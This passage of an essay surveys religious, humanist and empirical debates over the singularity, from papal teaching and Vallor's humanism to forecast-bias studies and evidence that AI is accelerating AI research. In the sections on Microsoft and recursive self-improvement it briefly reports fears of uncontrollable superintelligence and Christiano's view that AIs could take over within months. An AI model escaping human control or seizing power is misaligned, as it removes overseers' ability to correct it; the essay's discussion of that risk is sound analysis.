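Fukuyama bases human worth on capacities that come in degrees and that a newborn or a person with advanced dementia may largely lack. He therefore has to argue that such people still have this worth because they belong to a species whose genes normally produce all of these capacities. Catholic teaching avoids this difficulty because it does not make a person's worth depend on ability.

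*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, calls intelligence "an essential aspect of how humans are created" in God's image, but does not conclude that a more intelligent being is worth more. It holds that every person has the same dignity because God created them, including an unborn child, an unconscious patient and someone frail with age. On this view, a machine that outperformed people at every task would not change their dignity.

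The note also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, using the latter term for a change so deep that the result might no longer be human. Its objection is that both treat the body as an obstacle, whereas the Church regards a person as an inseparable unity of body and soul. This is a fair criticism of Moravec, but critical posthumanists such as Hayles criticise him on nearly the same grounds.

The note separately claims that AI cannot "replicate moral discernment" or form authentic relationships, as reported in LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025). A future machine might prove this wrong, but that would not refute the claim about dignity, which does not depend on humans being better at anything.

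Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence" (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Leo XIV was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and that the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah sat beside him. Olah said that his company needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

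Leo counsels humility and warns against seeking transcendence by earthly means instead of through faith. He sees in that ambition the temptation of Eve, whom the serpent promised that "ye shall be as gods". Palladium contrasts his humanism, which accepts that people are finite, with a "Promethean" humanism in Silicon Valley that measures people by how far they strive. One of its examples is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Olah's company, Anthropic. He hopes that AI will speed up medicine enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he admits that biology may not allow it.

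The Church runs hospitals worldwide and does not object to curing disease. A Catholic can welcome a drug for Alzheimer's, but should not look to an indefinite lifespan for salvation. The implications for a treatment that slowed ageing and added forty healthy years are less clear. Such a treatment would extend the work hospitals already do, and it would compete with faith only if people looked to it for salvation. Leo's warning therefore concerns what people want from a technology at least as much as what the technology does to them.

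These religious arguments don't bind anyone who doesn't believe in God, and a legislature in a country of many faiths can't ban an implant on the authority of Genesis. But some of the argument can be put in secular terms, and Habermas, who is not a believer, tried to do this in a speech in October 2001. His argument draws on the creation story, but people can assess it without accepting the story. God makes human beings free, and because God is not one of them, being made by God does not put any human under another. A person who designed another person would take over God's role while remaining a fellow human, which would destroy the equality between them.

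Equal dignity for the weak can also have secular grounds. The claim that only God can give the transcendence people long for is harder to put in secular terms. An unbeliever who thinks there is no other route to a life without death has no reason to stop looking for a technical one.

### A self that must be worked on

Religious defences can treat human nature as unfinished. Muhammad Faruque, a scholar of Islamic philosophy, argues in *Sculpting the Self* (2021) that a self is partly given and partly achieved. Bodies, societies and experience shape it, but it also has ethical and spiritual dimensions that people develop through effort. He draws on three Muslim thinkers, including the seventeenth-century Persian philosopher Mulla Sadra and the twentieth-century poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal.

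Sadra held that things change in their substance, not only in their qualities. In his view, the human soul begins as bodily and can become spiritual and outlive the body. Iqbal went further and wrote that people do not have personal immortality by right and must earn it. Taken alone, these ideas could be mistaken for transhumanism, because both thinkers expect humans to become much more than they are and believe they should.

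The difference is in how the change comes about. On this account, patience is valuable because of what a person becomes by acquiring it, so a device that installed patience overnight would bypass the process that makes it valuable. This objection does not apply to tools that support the effort. Sufis in fifteenth-century Yemen, for example, drank coffee to stay awake for their night prayers, but they still had to pray themselves. One question to ask about a technology, on this account, is therefore whether it helps people do the work or does it for them.

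A transhumanist might object that the distinction is sentimental. If a pill made a cruel man kind, his family would hardly complain that he had not struggled enough. That is true, and it shows that results matter too. But Faruque's sources are also concerned with the man himself, whom they see as moving towards God. This part of the account depends on religious belief as much as the Catholic account does.

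### Humanism without a blueprint

The idea that humans make themselves also has a long history in Europe. The Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he alone had no fixed nature and could shape himself as he chose. Palladium traces the Promethean tradition back to Pico. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, uses a similar idea to defend humanity against those who want to leave it behind.

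Vallor (2024) had already objected, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, that talk of "superhuman" machines erases what is most important about being human. She gives her positive view in an interview with the journalist Sigal Samuel for Vox, reposted as *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026). Samuel suggests that people are all "already transhuman in some sense", since they have always altered themselves with things like meditation, eyeglasses and antidepressants. Vallor agrees, and calls it naive to think that humans have a blueprint that technology takes them away from. She says humans have been changing themselves with language, tools and culture "from the moment we climbed down from the trees".

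Vallor takes the term "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. As far as anyone knows, she says, only humans have to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently from the day before or to keep the promises they have made. She regards this as a responsibility and also "a bit of a curse". For Vallor, a person who decides to keep an old promise is making herself just as much as one who decides to change, so the drive to exceed limits, which Kurzweil considers essentially human, is only half of self-making.

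Vallor shares many of the critical posthumanists' objections to classical humanism, including that it treats other living things as mere tools. But she denies that correcting this error requires leaving humans out. She argues that classical humanism overlooked how much people depend on a larger living system, and that their value is tied to the value of everything else in it.

Samuel's essay in Vox calls for a "new humanism" to oppose the successionists, and she wants it to include a hopeful picture of the future. Samuel could be excited by a world of many kinds of minds, including animals, augmented humans and conscious AIs. Vallor says that nothing in her own humanism rules out such a world. She sees no principled reason why a machine mind would be impossible, though she has no assurance that one is possible. She resents companies selling language models "disguised as minds".

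Vallor does not reduce this to a rule, but her remarks suggest what to ask about a proposed change:

- After the change, will people still decide how to live and be able to keep their commitments?
- Does it sustain the communities and natural systems they depend on?
- Did they choose it, or did somebody impose it on them?

An antidepressant that lets a man keep his promises to his children easily passes the test. An implant that quietly adjusts its owner's wishes to suit an advertiser fails, even if it feels pleasant. The permanent handover to a benevolent AI that Teslo's acquaintances in San Francisco expected also fails, because people would no longer decide anything important.

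Critics of this approach suspect that it can't rule out anything people choose for themselves. Someone who wants to become a vast digital mind can argue that humans have always remade themselves, the answer that troubled Herbrechter. Vallor can object if the project takes resources that others need, or if the new mind would no longer be free to choose. Otherwise she seems to have no grounds for objecting, whereas Fukuyama, Agar and the Pope do. Her openness to new kinds of minds suggests that she might accept this.

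Her own resistance to transhumanism is mostly about priorities. When life on the planet is fragile, she says, survival is already a positive future, and dreams of utopia distract people from present needs. If people had security and enough to live on, they would "naturally generate the instruments of transcendence". A transhumanist could accept those priorities and still ask when, if ever, present needs will be met. Smallpox was also an ancient problem, and people ended it partly by working on something no earlier generation had been able to do.

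### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025, Microsoft became the first, or at least the most conspicuous, of the largest technology companies to put the word "humanist" in the name of its goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, set up a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) gives the company's short definition as advanced AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to" humanity.

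Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that work on particular problems, with limits on how far they can act alone. His main example is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, which solved 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. He argues that such specialised systems would be easier to contain than one unlimited mind. He says that humans matter more than AI, and that avoiding harm comes before acceleration. He admits that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee control of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people.

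Interviewed for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". In Albergotti's summary, Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Keeping that promise would put Microsoft at a disadvantage if its competitors did not do the same, and Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems may develop faster.

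The statement commits Microsoft to very little that an outsider could check. Suleyman names no capability the company will refuse to build, no limit on autonomy, no outside auditor and no penalty for breaking its word. He says only that the systems "tend towards" being specialised, and one of his three examples, an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, act and feel supported, is hard to describe as specialised.

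His humanism is also more traditional than Vallor's. He wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain" and AI to be subordinate, and he does not discuss whether a machine could have interests of its own. Vallor would share his wish to keep people in charge of their future, but she thinks ranking humans above everything else was classical humanism's mistake.

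## Do religious roots and convenient dates discredit the forecasts?

Suleyman, Vallor and the Pope disagree about how people should respond to the prospect of superhuman machines. Other critics question why anyone expects such machines. They argue that the singularity is an old hope of salvation, or an old ambition to breed better people, restated in technical language, and that forecasters pick dates that suit them. These criticisms are aimed at the forecasters, but whether the forecasts come true depends on the machines, and there was some direct evidence about the machines by late 2026.

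### Salvation history with computers

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in detail with the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis. The apocalypses describe a world split between good and evil, in which believers feel they do not belong. They promise that God will soon replace it with a perfect world, where the faithful will live in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same elements in the forecasts, where the split is between machine minds and mortal flesh, evolution takes God's role, and a computer supplies the new body. He also notes that promises on this scale can bring prestige and research money to robotics.

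Krüger also finds a more recent source in the Enlightenment, when writers came to believe that progress followed a law and would speed up. Edward Gibbon thought it would be "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity", and Kurzweil describes it in similar terms. According to Krüger, people had reason to support this idea because the benefits might arrive in their own lifetime and anyone who committed to the effort could count on a share. He cites the German scholar Ernst Benz's view that this impatience is older still, because Christian salvation history also speeds up as the end approaches.

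Krüger traces the idea of the singularity as a border back to American history. From the Puritans onwards, settlers drew a line between civilization and wilderness, and once the land was settled, Americans applied the same image to science. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, called his plan for American research *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Krüger points out that Kurzweil predicts the search for knowledge will end exactly a century later, in 2045. That is probably a coincidence, since Kurzweil got the date from a calculation about computing power.

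The Book of Revelation also lists signs that the end is near, and Krüger compares them with the milestones Kurzweil expects before the singularity. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) looks for such signs too, and suggests that the beginning might look like one week in November 2026. His examples include a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rival proofs of another conjecture, which Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart. Other mathematicians can check these proofs, unlike the signs in Revelation.

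Krüger also notes two differences between the singularity and Christian ideas of the end times. Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can describe what follows the singularity. Christian salvation depends on God's judgement of a person's conduct, but the singularity is supposed to make immortality available to everyone alive. Unitarian Universalists also promised salvation to all, and Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian, but Krüger warns against giving this connection much weight because other forecasters reached the same conclusion.

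Looser resemblances to religious prophecy are easier to find, but they don't show whether a forecast is right. Climate scientists also describe warning signs, a threshold and a possible catastrophe, and this has no bearing on whether the ice is melting. Krüger concludes that the singularity is "a cultural rather than a technological idea", but it could easily be both, and he says that he is not evaluating whether it is technically feasible.

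### General AI and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres propose a more sinister ancestor, eugenics, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

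Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people. Later in the century, a second wave of eugenicists turned to genetic technology and left the choices to parents. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and see the pursuit of general AI as its continuation. In their view, the aim is still a superior intelligence, but engineers now hope to build it. Gebru and Torres also argue that old prejudices about who counts as intelligent have survived, and that the promise of utopia helps companies excuse the harm they do to people today.

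Some of the links are real. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper about GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement organized by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. That statement also defended claims about average differences in IQ between racial groups.

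The goal of general AI has other origins. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, already wanted machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Good came to his argument through statistics and computing. Gebru and Torres therefore explain more about who promoted and funded the goal after 2000 than about where it came from.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label usefully describes assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen wants it to speed up, but both think that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs the label covers holds them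 all, since an effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

Torres also calls the bundle a secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual, since whether someone worries more about AI than climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

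### What an origin can show

Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, but that was not evidence for or against it. Most astronomers were persuaded by the faint microwave radiation that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected in the mid-1960s. An idea's eugenic origins don't settle whether it is true either. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists, and scientists who abhor their politics routinely use their statistical methods.

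In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of books by Adam Becker and Adam Kirsch, Ćirković (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence. He readily counts St Paul's "we shall be changed" among transhumanism's cultural roots, but treats the possibility of superintelligent AI as an empirical question that no political argument can settle. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling such AI a fantasy while demanding regulation to prevent it. The two positions are easier to combine than Ćirković allows, because companies can do a lot of harm while trying to build something impossible. Ćirković also attributes Becker's scepticism largely to his politics, but a doubter's motives no more refute his doubts than believers' motives refute the forecast.

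A forecast's origins do matter when the forecaster asks others to trust his judgement. If a man longs to live for ever and would predict the singularity whatever the evidence, his prediction gives others no reason to expect it, though critics still have to answer his arguments. Kulveit's account of successionism undercuts believers' testimony in the same way.

A history of the idea can also reveal neglected alternatives. People who inherit a story that ends in either paradise or destruction may overlook less dramatic outcomes, such as AI that transforms some industries and then levels off. They may also overlook Gebru and Torres's recommendation to build systems that perform defined tasks and that outsiders can test.

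Their history is also a reason to be suspicious of ranking minds on one scale, as Chalmers did when he described superintelligence by comparing humans with mice. If intelligence is many different abilities, a machine could improve enormously at some of them and hardly at all at others. Researchers can test this without settling the history of eugenics, by measuring whether gains in one kind of work carry over to another.

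### Convenient dates

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the best-known evidence of wishful thinking in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She noticed that many of her male colleagues hoped to upload their brains and escape death. As Krüger retells it, almost all of the futurists she looked at expected immortality to arrive within their own lifetimes, when they would be about 70. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later turned the observation into the "Maes–Garreau law", according to which people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date they can expect to live to see.

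Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 257 predictions about AI since 1950 in their database, only 95 gave dates. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these. Twelve of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of expected death, about 17 per cent would fall within that range, so the excess is small.

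AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second check from the same collection. If people expected AI to arrive just before they died, old people would predict a much shorter wait than young people. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

This does not quite refute Maes, who was talking about immortality, not human-level AI. People who hope that AI will save them also have no reason to predict that it will arrive in the last years of their lives, because an earlier date would save them too. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He could reach 2045 only with luck or the medical advances he predicts. His hope of living that long gives him a motive to favor that date, but it does not show that he arrived at the date because of it.

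Armstrong and Sotala did find that 34 of the 95 dated predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters who choose such a date can describe their work as urgent, and they will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead. If forecasters had been tracking progress towards a fixed event, the later ones should usually have expected a shorter wait.

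Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that the clustering is only weak evidence of bias. Almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range. People who expect AI in two centuries also have less reason to publish a date, so a collection of public statements will contain too few of them.

The study's most quoted result was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, but Krüger still repeated the result in 2021. He also wrote, incorrectly, that all 257 predictions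 gave a date.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. Optimism may have drawn them to the work, the work may have made them optimistic, or they may have known something others did not. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and the groups are small.

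Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for distrusting the dates. Experts forecast well when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, and nobody had yet seen a single human-level AI. They also distinguished "grind", known work whose duration people can estimate, from "insight", a new idea whose timing they can't predict. Kurzweil and Vinge treated AI largely as grind, in the form of faster hardware, so their forecasts needed a further argument that AI required no great new insight.

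### How the dates have fared

In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without a superhuman mind, although what counts as the means is debatable. His outer limit of 2030 had not yet passed in late 2026.

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Because he has kept that date, his forecast can be proved wrong, unlike that of someone who always says "twenty years". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass by 2029 requires a much harder test, with two-hour interviews.

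Kurzweil's date has held up better than his reasoning. In 1999 he expected an affordable personal computer to match a human brain by about 2023. The fastest consumer graphics card of 2023 cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵ in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use. Both figures are below the 10¹⁶ he estimated for a brain. AI still advanced quickly, because companies bought enormous numbers of chips and researchers found better methods.

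Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cheaper chips alone would have brought much slower progress, and spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

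METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. That length rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software, so a model that does well on them may still be poor at other work.

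None of this tests Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which depends on how fast computing power per dollar grows after the early 2030s.

### Faster progress and an explosion

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to report that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic says Claude wrote about 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. Its staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely an overestimate. The same model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

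Good's argument requires more than useful tools. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nearly every technology helps to improve itself to some extent. They call acceleration self-sustaining only if AI progress would keep getting faster without more human researchers or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger mathematical case in which capabilities would reach infinity in finite time.

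Their test of whether progress sustains itself follows one improvement around the loop. Suppose researchers make their algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. Past data suggest that this raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points. The question is how much research productivity rises with each point:

- At 9 per cent a point, productivity rises by about 0.6 per cent, which eventually makes the algorithms another 0.6 per cent more efficient. The next rounds add about 0.36 and 0.2 per cent, and the total levels off at about 2.5 per cent.
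- At about 15 per cent a point, every round adds as much as the one before.
- Above that, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates without outside help.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in productivity at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, the average gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made researchers about nine times as productive. On this estimate, AI already speeds up progress considerably, but the process would not sustain itself.

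Recent gains can differ from the average. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Nobody has published the data needed to rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. They also say some of their other inputs are guesses.

There are also reasons to expect the loop to weaken. If training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times more efficient saves $45 million. Another tenfold gain saves only $4.5 million, because almost all the remaining cost is in the other process. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI could also improve the second process. Shortages of chips for experiments or of good training data could have the same effect.

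AI could also become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, while improving slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, the forecasts would have been right that machines would speed up their own development, but wrong that everything else would follow.

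METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week study inside Anthropic. According to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, from Știrile ProTV, METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it warned that this figure was uncertain. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

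By these figures, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That is a large effect, but a jump to a faster pace doesn't mean the pace will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues' model could produce a speed-up of this size with the loop still below the threshold.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, shortly before a share offering that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic therefore had an interest in appearing to be near an intelligence explosion. These are good reasons to want an independent study with published data, but they do not show that METR's estimate is wrong, and the finding about autonomy is unflattering to Anthropic. Cunningham also works for METR, so his paper is not a fully independent check.

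The report prompted several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He also asks why they needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Everyone will soon know whether a forecast for 2027 was right, so it doesn't protect its author the way a date twenty years away would.

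Many of these forecasters also fear what they predict. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause until safety work has caught up. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that leading AI researchers issued a similar warning in September. Krüger's comparison can still apply to these forecasters, because the Christian apocalypse includes destruction as well as salvation, but a wish to live for ever cannot explain why they expect to die.

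Christiano and Sutton both expect machines to surpass people, and Sutton thinks people should welcome it. Better measurements of the feedback loop could show whether this forecast is right, but not whether people should pause AI development or welcome being surpassed.

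## Do the forecasts leave out distinctively human qualities?

Most singularity forecasts treat intelligence as skill at solving problems. Since the 1960s, critics have objected that this leaves out the body, emotion, relationships, experience and death, which shape every human life. Some of them predict that machines without these qualities will never become generally intelligent, which would make the forecasts wrong. Others claim that no machine could ever have them, or that a world run by beings without them would have lost something valuable. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, if machines outperformed people at every task but felt nothing, the forecasts would be correct and the result might still be terrible.

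### Skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that intelligence needs a body. AI researchers in the 1960s were trying to write down the facts and rules behind intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus replied that people mostly rely on skill. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly, but a practised driver responds to the road without consulting the rules.

Dreyfus's deeper objection concerned how to decide which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, record, jockey and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list every fact that might matter, and a rule for picking out the relevant ones would need further rules for applying it. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they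 have bodies and needs, so some things already matter to them. For example, people in a stuffy classroom notice the windows and ignore the chalk dust.

Dreyfus concluded in 2007 that a program would need "a model of a body very much like ours", with human needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought Kurzweil might be able to imagine such a model, but that it had no chance of being built. He left open the possibility of artificial intelligence in principle, since someone might build an artificial body from parts enough like human ones.

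Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already answered an early version of the argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He agreed that Merleau-Ponty had exposed the faults of crude models of human behaviour. But he argued that this would count against intelligent robots only if computers had to follow such models, which they don't.

Both men were partly right. Dreyfus was right that rules would not be enough. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in a Daoist story who carves an ox with effortless skill. No list of if-then rules could cover every angle of his wrist, and the real breakthroughs in robotics have come from imitation and trial and error. Yet these robots run on digital computers, as Papert would have expected.

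Dreyfus used table tennis as an example of a skill that would be hard to program, because the computer has to finish its calculations before the ball arrives. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. By spring 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities. Both machines need some kind of body to do their work, but their bodies are not much like a human's and they don't feel hunger.

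Mathematics does not seem to require a body. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, AI companies were posting claimed proofs of open conjectures.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, predicting well, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that this requires grounding, a consistent link between symbols and something outside them, which need not be physical. For example, a program that runs code and reads the error messages learns what its actions cause. They concede that physical intuition may need a body, but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition.

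Their conclusion depends on that definition, and anyone who thinks general intelligence includes physical tasks, such as moving a sofa up a staircase, will reject it. They also imagine an agent that earns money online with the help of a person who transfers funds, proves identity and passes websites' bot checks. This agent has no body of its own and relies on that person's body and legal standing.

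### Brittle software and slow experiments

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". He thought many of his colleagues believed that people are only patterns of information and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also expected computers to transform life and matter within decades.

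His most testable objection was that software does not improve the way hardware does. He called programs brittle and said they break before they bend. His new laptop was far faster than the one he had owned ten years earlier, yet indexing his files now took all night instead of an hour. He considered whether a neural network might become intelligent just by growing, but he thought that whatever can change quickly can't change very much. For example, germs soon evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

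Kurzweil's reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, diagnoses "engineer's pessimism" in people too close to today's difficulties. In 1985, he recalls, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many scoffed at a plan to finish in 15 years. At a constant pace, the work would have taken 10,000 years. If the yearly output doubles, the fraction finished after n years is

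(2ⁿ − 1) / 10,000,

which passes 1 in the fourteenth year. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and announced an essentially complete sequence in 2003.

Reading a genome is one well-defined job, so its history doesn't show that software must improve in the same way. But Lanier's comparison with germs has not held up well. Engineers have used broadly similar training methods to produce networks that translate, write programs and prove theorems. He was right that programmers would not write such abilities by hand, but the networks acquired them through training.

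He also warned that a machine can pass Turing's test because people have lowered their standards. He wrote that Americans were already taking out loans they didn't need in order to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. His warning is a good reason to be wary of any test that relies on human judges, but it does not apply to mathematical proofs, because their correctness does not depend on who reads them.

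Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes–Garreau law, accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he denies that the results would be sudden. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. If a machine surpassed human intelligence on Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday in 2045, Kelly expects that "not much" would happen the next day. In *The Thinkism Fallacy* he says that solving problems also requires imagination, perseverance and intuition, and suggests that humans could supply them.

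One of the scenarios Kelly rejects has an AI solving protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which suggests that Kelly underestimated what calculation could do. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that researchers had determined by experiment over half a century.

Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test on cells, animals and patients. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need the seven years of testing. It could choose better tests and run more of them at once, but a trial of whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives has to last a long time. Kelly's argument is therefore a serious problem for the dates Kurzweil predicts for medical advances, but a smaller one for Good's intelligence explosion, since many AI software experiments take only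 hours.

### Emotion and social life

Kurzweil denies that his forecast leaves out emotion. In *The Singularity Is Near* he includes emotional and moral intelligence among the human abilities that machines will acquire. He has also said that being funny or expressing love is the most advanced use of human intelligence. On this view, emotion is another hard engineering problem, which his forecast already takes into account.

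The evidence supports him on recognising emotions. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which include questions about what people would feel and how best to handle a situation. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. The tests have fixed answers and do not measure what it would be like to rely on a model for years.

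Persuasion is a harder test, because the other person can argue back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader and rated the proposal again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

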